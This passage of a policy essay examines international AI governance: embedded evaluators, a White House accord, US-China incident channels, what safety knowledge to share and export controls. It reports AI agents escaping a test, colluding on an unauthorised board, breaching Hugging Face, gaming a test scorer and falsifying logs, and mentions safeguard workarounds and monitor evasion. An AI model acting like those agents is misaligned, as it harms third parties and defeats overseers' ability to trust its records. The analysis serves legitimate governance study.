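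The rules also assume that manufacturers are mostly honest, an assumption that has failed in aviation. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, US prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the regulator, because employees had misled it about the aircraft's flight-control software. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion. Investigators could work without assigning blame because others could prosecute. An international AI body that offered developers the same protection would need national courts or another authority to deal with those who lie.

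### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2026 the AI industry itself offered to admit embedded evaluators, independent specialists who work in a developer's offices and use its internal systems. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to do so, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same with "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving METR, an outside evaluator, access to the company. Six people from METR received desks, company hardware and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow,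 agreed categories. METR can object to a removal in public without revealing what it removed.

Those terms took difficult negotiations to reach. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing people close to the talks, that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

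Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker positions than METR. Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators that are new to the work, and it pays one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. Some evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

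The agreements OpenAI signed in November offer less than Altman had promised. Transluce, one of the four groups, writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends and decides on every request for further access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

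Conversations with staff are also restricted. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo Research, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, and that none of the groups can read the company's internal messages. According to thezvi, Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI told critics that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

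The Medicare breach shows how much the terms of an evaluator's agreement matter. An evaluator with METR's rights at Anthropic could have published a finding about such an incident. An unreleased model carried out the breach, and Transluce's agreement bars it from publishing results on models that exist only inside OpenAI. Transluce could have told OpenAI's board committee on safety, but it could not have published the finding for the Australian government to read.

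According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but concedes the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that banks do not choose their examiners and cannot dismiss them.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and has no legal force, though Görgen quotes its description as "morally binding". The companies promised four layers of control:

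- They will monitor what their models can do in areas such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and make sure that the models do not break into other systems.
- An internal team will check that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator will check the same thing.
- An independent committee of each company's board will receive the reports and see that the company acts on them.

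The first layer covers both misuse and loss of control, since dangerous knowledge of chemistry is mainly a worry about users and unintended hacking is a worry about the models themselves. The auditor judges only whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), so a company could pass with weak controls that work as designed. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, and the government appoints no common auditor. The accord's text allows that it "may make sense" to turn the promises into law later.

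No public authority in the United States or abroad receives the reports. OpenAI has said its November agreements help fulfil the Accord. This is probably true, because the Accord requires much less than Altman's pledge did.

| Arrangement | Who appoints the evaluator? | Who pays? | Who reads the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic provides offices and equipment | The public, after limited redactions |
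| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, which can hold back approval to publish |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each person | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing | A board committee in full; the public in part |
| White House Accord | Each company | Left open | A committee of the company's board |
| Air accident under Annex 13 | The country where the accident happened | That country's government | The countries involved and the public |

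Every evaluator in the AI arrangements depends on the company it examines for its role. METR's freedom to publish is an improvement, but Anthropic granted it and can decline to renew it. A foreign government would also notice that the companies chose mostly British and American organisations.

An international body could fairly easily change who pays evaluators, by funding them from a levy on every frontier developer. It could also receive the unredacted reports that now stop at a board committee, if governments agreed on how to protect them. Appointing the evaluators would be harder. OpenAI already screens Transluce's staff for security, and a government would want at least as much say over foreigners entering a laboratory it considers vital. The IAEA has a compromise in which a state can object to a particular inspector, but the agency's board can take up repeated refusals that obstruct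 its work. A developer could likewise have the right to reject a named person, but not to leave the post empty.

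## How could a state tell an accident from an attack?

OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach by email. As an American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect that the United States had ordered the breach. A government on worse terms with Washington might have thought the email was a cover story. Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents compromised in July 2026, had no explanation for the first few days. Its case shows how much investigators can learn about why AI agents broke in, and how long that takes.

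### What happened at Hugging Face

The breach began while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* counts more than 70,000 messages and reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack. They were in Hugging Face's main systems from Saturday 11 July until Monday 13 July, when the company cut them off. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

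On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had informed the police. The company did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI came forward five days later, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts.

The explanation of the motive then changed. In July OpenAI said its models had only been trying to solve the test, and Fortune (2026) reported that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for the answers. On 26 August, after working at OpenAI's offices for METR, three investigators published a different account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to a summary by Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on the whole test, and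 they spent the following days trying to get the test's scorer to accept it. On this account, they were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked, and stealing answers was secondary.

Both explanations are innocent, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. But the investigators' account did not appear until 44 days after the intrusion ended, even though they had OpenAI's cooperation and the agents' own messages. Even those records were unreliable. The agents had tried to tamper with logs, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were falsified.

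### If the target had been a government

If the agents had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, over a weekend its security staff would have seen hundreds of coordinated programs exploring the system and moving from one machine to another. They might have traced the traffic to an American company within days, but that would not have shown whether anyone intended the intrusion. Chinese officials would have given little weight to the company's statement that nobody had ordered it.

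Some of the evidence that reassured Hugging Face would have alarmed a government. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious while it mapped out what it could do. Spies and military hackers preparing for later sabotage also explore quietly and avoid breaking things.

Most of the better clues emerge slowly. Agents that escape from a test will attack whatever seems useful for the test, so their victims may not be ones a spy agency would choose. For example, an American spy agency is very unlikely to have ordered the intrusions into American government websites, but outsiders took months to discover them. Investigators could also repeat the test with the same model and see whether it tries to break into outside systems without being told to. But a government that has just found intruders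 in its power grid's control system would have to decide what to do long before anyone could finish such an experiment.

### What the victim should do first

An institution that assumes misuse would begin with attribution, establishing who carried out an attack and on whose orders. The victim needs to know this before it can respond against the right party. Until then, it should tell the suspect as little as possible, because an attacker who learns which intrusions the victim has found also learns which ones it has missed.

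If the incident was a loss of control, the suspected developer is the party best placed to help. The developer can shut down its agents, list the systems they reached and identify the passwords they copied. It may not know everything its agents did, and the victim's records may fill in what is missing. The two can limit the damage if they exchange this information within hours, but a victim that stays silent or retaliates loses the developer's help.

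The victim has to respond before it knows whether it faces an accident or an attack. A few steps are safe in either case, such as disconnecting the affected machines, preserving the records and asking the other government to stop the traffic from its territory. The request is not an accusation, and an innocent government loses little by agreeing. If the intrusion continues after the other government has had time to act, the victim has better grounds to suspect an attack.

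### How much a warning is worth

A calculation with invented figures shows how the victim could weigh the other side's behaviour. A government finds AI agents in its tax authority's network and traces them to a developer in a rival state. From what it knows of the rival, it estimates a 30% chance that the intrusion is a deliberate attack. The rival then gives notice that one of its companies has lost control of an AI system.

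Suppose 90% of innocent states would send such a notice, and 60% of attackers would send one as a cover story. In 100 cases like this, 30 are attacks and 70 are accidents, so 18 attackers and 63 innocent states send notices. Since 18 of the 81 notices come from attackers, a notice lowers the chance of an attack only from 30% to 22%.

Opening the developer's logs is harder to fake. If 10% of attackers and 80% of innocent states would do it, then out of 100 states, 30 of them attackers, 59 would open their logs and 3 of those would be attackers. The chance that the rival is an attacker therefore falls from 30% to about 5% if it opens the logs. The table also shows what the victim should conclude if the rival does nothing.

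| What the rival does | Attackers who would do it | Innocent states that would do it | Chance of an attack, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a notice | 60% | 90% | 22% |
| Sends no notice | 40% | 10% | 63% |
| Opens the logs | 10% | 80% | 5% |
| Refuses to open the logs | 90% | 20% | 66% |

Lowering the estimated chance of an attack from 22% to 5% can change what the victim does next. Suppose that sharing its own records with an attacker would do nine times as much harm as sharing them with an innocent state would do good. Sharing is then worthwhile only if the chance of an attack is below 10%, so the notice alone would not be enough, but opening the logs would be. If the two states were already in a crisis and the victim initially put the chance of an attack at 70%, its estimate would still be 23% after the logs were opened.

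These results assume that an innocent government knows about the escape, but OpenAI noticed the summer's breach only after it had ended. If only 20% of innocent states could send a notice in the first two days, while 60% of attackers still would, an early notice would raise the probability that the incident was an attack from 30% to 56%. Attackers can send notices early because they know what they have done and can prepare an excuse in advance. Governments would therefore have more reason to believe early warnings if developers monitored their agents well enough to detect escapes in time to send them.

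Logs are useful only if they are hard to forge. If 40% of attackers could produce convincing fakes, opening the logs would lower the chance that the incident was an attack only to 18%.

### Blaming a rogue AI

Every government has known since July 2026 that AI agents can break into a network without orders, so a false claim of an accident is now easier to believe. Governments accused of cyberattacks have often blamed independent hackers, and an AI system is even more convenient to blame because it can't be arrested.

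A state could also arrange an accident. An intelligence service might give an agent with weak safeguards a vaguely worded task and a connection to a rival's network. The logs would be genuine and contain no order to attack. Investigators would need to find out who set up the task and why the safeguards were weak, and the answer might still be ambiguous, because honest developers also remove safeguards for some tests. OpenAI says its models were operating under reduced safeguards when they reached Hugging Face.

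The victim can also lie. A government that wants a reason for sanctions might describe a rival's accident as an attack and withhold evidence that suggests otherwise.

An international body could make both lies harder by holding records that neither side could alter. For example, developers could send it a cryptographic commitment to their agents' logs every hour, so that inspectors could later confirm that nobody had rewritten the logs after the breach. This would not expose a state that had prepared false logs in advance or correct entries that the agents had falsified.

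### Harm that nobody intended

A victim can make a claim under international law without proving an attack. Under the duty of due diligence that Chesterman described, a state may be held responsible for harm it failed to prevent, even if it did not intend that harm.

In the leading case, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships.

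Applied to AI, this rule would direct attention to what a government knew before a breach. OpenAI's technical report describes agents communicating in unexpected ways in May and causing an outage in early July, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. But a company's knowledge does not automatically count as its government's. A foreign victim would have to show that officials knew of the danger or failed to take reasonable care, for instance by setting no containment rules for developers. Governments also disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 a group of experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States and China, listed it among voluntary norms.

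The rule lets a victim demand compensation and better safeguards without calling the other state an aggressor. It also discourages false claims that a rogue AI was responsible, since a state that blames an escaped system may be admitting that it failed to supervise the developer. Paying compensation would still be much better for a state than admitting a deliberate attack, so the excuse would remain tempting unless the victim could also demand the logs. If the consequences of admitting an accident were too severe, however, innocent states would be as tempted to stay silent as developers are.

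### The channel between Washington and Beijing

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents like these and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which differ slightly. The White House refers to "SI", for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI, and expected the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese text has "AI" and "in November".

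The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But Trump, who believes that the United States leads China by at least a year, told reporters, "I'm not looking to open it up." Although he was talking about technology in general, the remark suggests that the most informative step in the example, opening a developer's logs, would also be the hardest for Washington to agree to.

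The channel is meant for situations like the Hugging Face case. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that each side would be able to alert the other directly to serious incidents. He also expected the two sides to compare how they test models before release. China's public summary did not mention those subjects.

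Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, examined the plan in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 15 November. He called a hotline "a step in the right direction", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, he could not see how one government would convince the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that he believes the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond.

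Two days before Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, neither government had said publicly what counts as an incident, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether "incident" covers a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI or a market crash. The definition affects who should staff the channel, because a stolen model would be a matter for police and intelligence services, while an escaped agent would require engineers who can reach the developer at night.

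Bessent told CNBC that at the Shenzhen summit both presidents had also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement contains this agreement, though Rediff (2026) cites a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that Xi called for AI to remain under human control. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese summary of the meeting also promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for "strategic stability". By early December neither government had said whether the incident channel was working.

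If the military promise holds, a government could less easily excuse a major attack by blaming a military AI acting alone, because it would be admitting that it had broken its word. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither side has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and the two governments still have to decide which actions are major. The promise also does not cover private developers' agents, the source of the summer's breach.

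### The record of earlier hotlines

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. Including unexplained incidents was sensible because it let a government call before it knew the cause.

A notice can still fail if it does not reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and officers brought President Yeltsin the briefcase with his nuclear launch controls. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

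China and the United States have a worse record of talking in a crisis. Chinese leaders left calls unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided near Hainan Island in 2001, according to Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. China also left a separate line between the defence ministries unused in 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and in 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Calls on that line require 48 hours' notice, which is as long as most of the weekend intrusion at Hugging Face took.

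When the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the two governments disagreed about whether it was an accident. The United States blamed a faulty map and sent a senior diplomat to Beijing to explain. China rejected the explanation but later accepted $28 million for the building and $4.5 million for the victims. Compensation without agreement on the motive may also be the most a state could expect if a rival's AI system escaped and harmed it.

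Military talks have been just as fragile. Annual meetings on safety at sea and in the air, held under a 1998 agreement, stopped in August 2022 after Pelosi's visit and resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The talks are working now. The two militaries' crisis-communication group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports another round of maritime talks in the week of the Shenzhen summit. But the earlier failures came when relations were at their worst, as they would be during a suspected AI attack.

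Karson and Koh designed their channel with these failures in mind. They would put it in civilian agencies, since governments tend to suspend military contacts first, and exchange routine messages so that staff on both sides know each other before a crisis. The State Department could run the American side with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI there. The channel is modeled on the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create in 1987. Those centers send written notices, which arrive even if officials don't want to answer the telephone.

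They would limit the channel to technical facts and exclude discussion of blame. An engineer could then report that an agent had left a test at a certain hour and used certain addresses, without waiting for lawyers to decide what the government was admitting. The victim could check each fact against its own records, so a state that invented details would risk being contradicted. This would make the report more informative than the bare notice in the worked example.

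Their definition of an incident is harder to apply. It covers a single event in which a faulty, hacked, misused or unpredictable AI system endangers lives or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. Agents that quietly explored a ministry's files would probably not qualify, although a government might mistake them for spies. Karson and Koh would also send clearly hostile acts by states to other channels. In the first hours nobody may know whether an intrusion is hostile, so the channel would have to accept unexplained incidents, as the 1971 agreement did.

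## What should be kept secret and what shared?

Even if a government shares only technical facts about how an escaped agent got into a hospital's network, it reveals a flaw that a criminal could use against another hospital. If it keeps the flaw secret, another developer's agent may find and use it too.

An institution built to prevent misuse would lean towards secrecy. It would guard model weights, restrict the results of dangerous-capability tests, and hold back some research that could help rivals or criminals build stronger systems. An institution built to prevent loss of control would want every developer, including those in rival states, to know how to monitor and contain its own models.

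### Cooperating with a rival

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, explain that both sides wanted to avoid accidental escalation and the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets.

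They identify four risks that a state takes when it works on AI safety with a rival:

- The work may make the most capable AI systems stronger everywhere.
- It may help the rival more than the state itself.
- It may expose secrets outside AI, for example if researchers need to know the weaknesses of a country's digital infrastructure to estimate what an AI system could attack.
- The rival may use its access to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

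Bucknall and colleagues apply these tests to four areas of research. They consider verification methods and shared protocols easier to work on together than research infrastructure and evaluations of AI models. Verification mostly confirms what a developer has already claimed, so it does little to improve anyone's AI. Partners could still build a backdoor into the verification tools to fake compliance, so the paper suggests developing the tools in the open and paying people to find flaws.

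The ranking compares areas only by how dangerous cooperation would be, because Bucknall and colleagues leave the benefits to later research. They also don't rate alignment research, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, as a separate area.

Strict secrecy would disrupt cooperation that already exists. In 2017, China overtook the United Kingdom as the country whose researchers most often co-write AI safety papers with Americans, though Americans write most of their papers without foreign co-authors.

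### Six kinds of knowledge

The case for secrecy is strongest for **model weights**. Outsiders with a copy could repeat a developer's tests, but they could also remove the safeguards or pass the copy on. Evaluators can run many of the same tests on the developer's machines. Bucknall and colleagues propose sharing ways to protect weights instead, including methods that let a third party check the protection without seeing the weights. Countries already agree on standards for encryption while keeping their systems secret. A state also benefits if its rival guards weights well, since a thief could sell them to anybody.

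**Training methods** are almost as sensitive, because a rival can use a better method immediately. But a developer could report its failures without revealing its whole method. If it found that rewarding quick answers had taught a model to hide mistakes, it could warn others about that one reward.

Sharing **dangerous-capability tests** would let governments compare models from different countries. However, the methods testers use to get a model to perform at its best can also improve it in ordinary use. For example, telling models to "think step by step" raised their scores on many tasks, and some developers have built the instruction into their products. A precise test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to develop that ability a way to measure progress.

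Bucknall and colleagues suggest cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased content, but tests on these subjects would reveal little about catastrophic risks. Tests for loss of control seem a better choice to me. For example, a test of whether a model obeys a command to stop contains no instructions for making a weapon. The exact questions should still stay private, because a model that has seen them in training may get a misleadingly high score.

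Sharing **alignment and monitoring methods** would help most against loss of control, since every developer needs them. Bucknall and colleagues think states could share techniques that reliably stop an AI system from copying or improving itself without human approval, provided this reveals no commercial or military secrets. They also think jointly testing the systems that monitor AI models is less risky than jointly testing the models themselves. A developer should keep some details of its monitor private, such as the exact behaviour that triggers an alert, because a criminal or a deceptive model could use them to avoid detection.

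**Incident reports** help other developers look for the same fault. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that companies keep private. Bucknall and colleagues want states to agree on what counts as an incident and who should receive which details.

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a call for control of frontier models, asking governments to share reports of serious incidents. Biometric Update reports that twenty-two leaders signed it, but not those of the United States or China. Five days later Singapore proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards that would begin with comparable tests and cross-border incident reporting.

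An incident report can help attackers if it describes a flaw that nobody has repaired. Security researchers usually tell the software's maker first and publish after a fix or a deadline, often 90 days. AI developers could do the same, but if other laboratories' agents might also exploit the flaw, they would have to warn those laboratories much sooner.

**Containment standards** are the easiest to share. For example, a rule that a model under test must have no route to the internet helps every laboratory without making any model more capable. The main danger is that states and companies may try to write standards that favour them. Bucknall and colleagues cite telecommunications standards that Chinese organisations promoted internationally and China then imposed on foreign companies, though they consider such abuse exceptional.

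Most of these kinds of knowledge can be divided, with one part going to rivals and the other staying private.

| Knowledge | What developers in rival states could receive | What should stay restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Security standards and ways to check them | The weights |
| Training methods | Warnings about methods that produced dangerous behaviour | Methods that mainly make models more capable |
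| Dangerous-capability tests | Testing procedures and broad results | Test questions, detailed results and ways of drawing out dangerous abilities |
| Alignment and monitoring | Methods that add little capability | Settings of a particular monitor |
| Incident reports | What the system did, its warning signs and how staff stopped it | Flaws that nobody has repaired |
| Containment standards | The full standard | The security layout of a particular site |

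### Safety methods that also make models more capable

Some safety methods are harder to classify. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. This can make the model better at following instructions and refusing harmful requests, but it also makes the model more useful. Bucknall and colleagues cite it as an example of safety research that improves performance.

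Invented figures can illustrate when sharing such a method would reduce the danger of losing control. Suppose a rival carries out four large training runs a year, each with a 2% chance of ending in a serious loss of control. The chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%. A shared method halves the risk of each run but also makes training cheaper.

- If the rival now carries out six runs a year, the chance falls to about 6%.
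- At eight runs, it is back to about 8%.
- At ten runs, it rises to nearly 10%.

The method therefore helps only if the rival less than doubles its number of runs. The calculation assumes that the rival would not have discovered the method anyway. It also leaves out misuse, and a state that fears an attack would count the rival's stronger models as a loss too.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. Governments would not have to decide case by case whether to share such methods, since nobody could lawfully develop them. But officials would have to judge a method by its likely effects, which even its inventors may not know. A broad ban might have stopped the development of reinforcement learning from human feedback, leaving developers with models that were less capable but also harder to direct.

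The case for a ban is stronger when research adds a lot of capability and little safety, or makes cheating easier. For example, a better way to spread training across many small sites would help a state hide a forbidden run.

States that already limit training compute could instead allow a safety method that also makes training more efficient, and lower the limit to compensate. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations and the method halved the compute needed to reach a given ability, a new limit of 5 × 10²⁵ would keep models at roughly their previous level. Someone would first have to measure the efficiency gain, and states would have to accept a stricter limit each time they allowed such a method.

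### The American order of June 2026

Nonproliferation tries to prevent harm by denying others a dangerous technology, and the US government has already applied this logic to AI models that people use over the internet. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

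Researchers at Amazon found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 12 June the US government imposed the ban on foreign nationals that led Anthropic to switch both models off for everyone. The ban applied inside the United States as well as abroad. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees and did not explain the security concern in detail.

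On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of American users, made up of more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again the next day.

Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. The legal basis was doubtful. Under export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable's users never see its weights or code, and that regulators have treated cloud computing as a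 service outside these rules. The government could reply that foreign laboratories might train their own models on Fable's answers, a technique called distillation.

The benefit to security is also disputed. Anthropic reported that several weaker models found the same flaws as Fable 5, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. One was Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that the American order did not affect. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion.

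Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two ways to decide whether to control a model. A government can ask whether the model lets an adversary do something new. According to Anthropic's evidence, the model in this case did not. Or a government can restrict any model with a sensitive ability, even if other available models have the same ability. Hoefer thinks this second approach would cover nearly every frontier model, but takes seriously its main argument, that "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated".

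Such controls can fail. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but programs such as PGP spread around the world anyway. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) notes two ways AI differs from encryption: companies run the leading models on their own servers and can cut off access, and most frontier models need hardware that few attackers could afford. Neither difference offers much protection against a hostile state.

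The order also had side effects. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that OpenAI, under government pressure, first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the administration had approved. Some investors complained that the freeze gave Chinese developers time to catch up, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze*.

The settlement led to more sharing within the United States. Anthropic promised to tell the government about serious ways around its safeguards and to let officials test the fixes. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for rating these workarounds. The ratings are based on how much a workaround adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could use it, and how easily others could find it. An international body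 could use similar criteria to decide how long to withhold an incident report.

Foreign safety testers lost some of their access to new models in the following months. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute early access, the first time it had left the institute out, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Nobody has confirmed why. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) then reported that the institute would not get new models from OpenAI either. By 11 October the White House had reversed a decision to block British testing, according to a Telegraph report cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

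Excluding the institute may keep a powerful hacking tool in fewer hands, but it also removes an independent check on the model's own behaviour. The British testers had already published evidence of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5. Export rules could exempt accredited foreign testers, who need to use a model but don't need its weights.

### The dispute over open weights

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and then can no longer control who has access. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting these models may make the world less safe if governments offer no supervised alternative. People who lose access would turn to unapproved tools, foreign providers or smuggled chips, leaving regulators less able to see what they do.

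The paper also raises a question of fairness. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips AI needs. For many other countries, adapting someone else's model is the most practical way to run AI under their own control.

Gomes cites a smuggling network that handled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited AI tools. This evidence shows that people evade controls on chips and workplace software, but not that restricting open weights would cause more harm than it prevents.

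Gomes has better evidence that keeping weights private does not guarantee safety. In a 2024 study, Qi and colleagues weakened a model's safeguards by training it on ten harmful examples. This cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service, which let customers adapt a model without downloading it.

The objection to open weights is that once they leave a provider's control, "they cannot be recalled", as Biometric Update puts it. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and every Fable 5 user received it when access returned. Had the weights been published, users could have kept the old version. They could also keep using an open-weight model if testers discovered after release that it deceived its operators.

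Gomes concedes that users can remove safeguards from open models and proposes building controls into AI chips. The chips would keep a signed record of large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved installations, and regularly confirm that they still followed the rules. But older chips would lack these controls for years, and small models already run on ordinary computers. Removing a model's safeguards also takes so little computing that it would not appear in a record of large training runs.

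An international body could apply Hoefer's first question to each planned release and ask what the weights would let people do that existing open models do not. If the weights add little, withholding them does little to protect anyone and deprives poorer countries of a useful tool. If they add a dangerous ability, outside testers should first examine the model on the developer's machines, and hospitals, banks and power companies should have time to repair the flaws it can find in their systems. The delay would need to be short, because a developer in a country outside the agreement could publish a similar model in the meantime.

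## Is the answer to a breach sanctions or technical containment?

Some government or company will eventually break whatever agreement states reach, perhaps by publishing model weights it had promised to withhold or by letting an AI agent into a hospital's network. States have decades of experience punishing governments that break arms agreements, but much less experience stopping software that is doing damage without anyone's orders.

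### How enforcement against states works

The IAEA cannot itself punish a country that breaks the rules. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, describe a procedure in which the agency controls only the first two steps:

- Inspectors report to the agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 countries, which decides whether the state has kept its obligations.
- If the board thinks it has not, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council.
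- The Council can order sanctions such as trade restrictions, travel bans and asset freezes, which each UN member then has to apply at home.
- The Council can also authorise military action.

Any of the Council's five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto the last two steps.

Iran's case went through the whole procedure. An exiled opposition group exposed its secret nuclear programme in 2002, and IAEA inspectors then found that it had broken its obligations. The IAEA's board referred the case in 2006, and the first UN sanctions followed that December. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme and extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew from this deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. Iran kept to the terms for a time, as IAEA reports confirmed, and then began to breach them.

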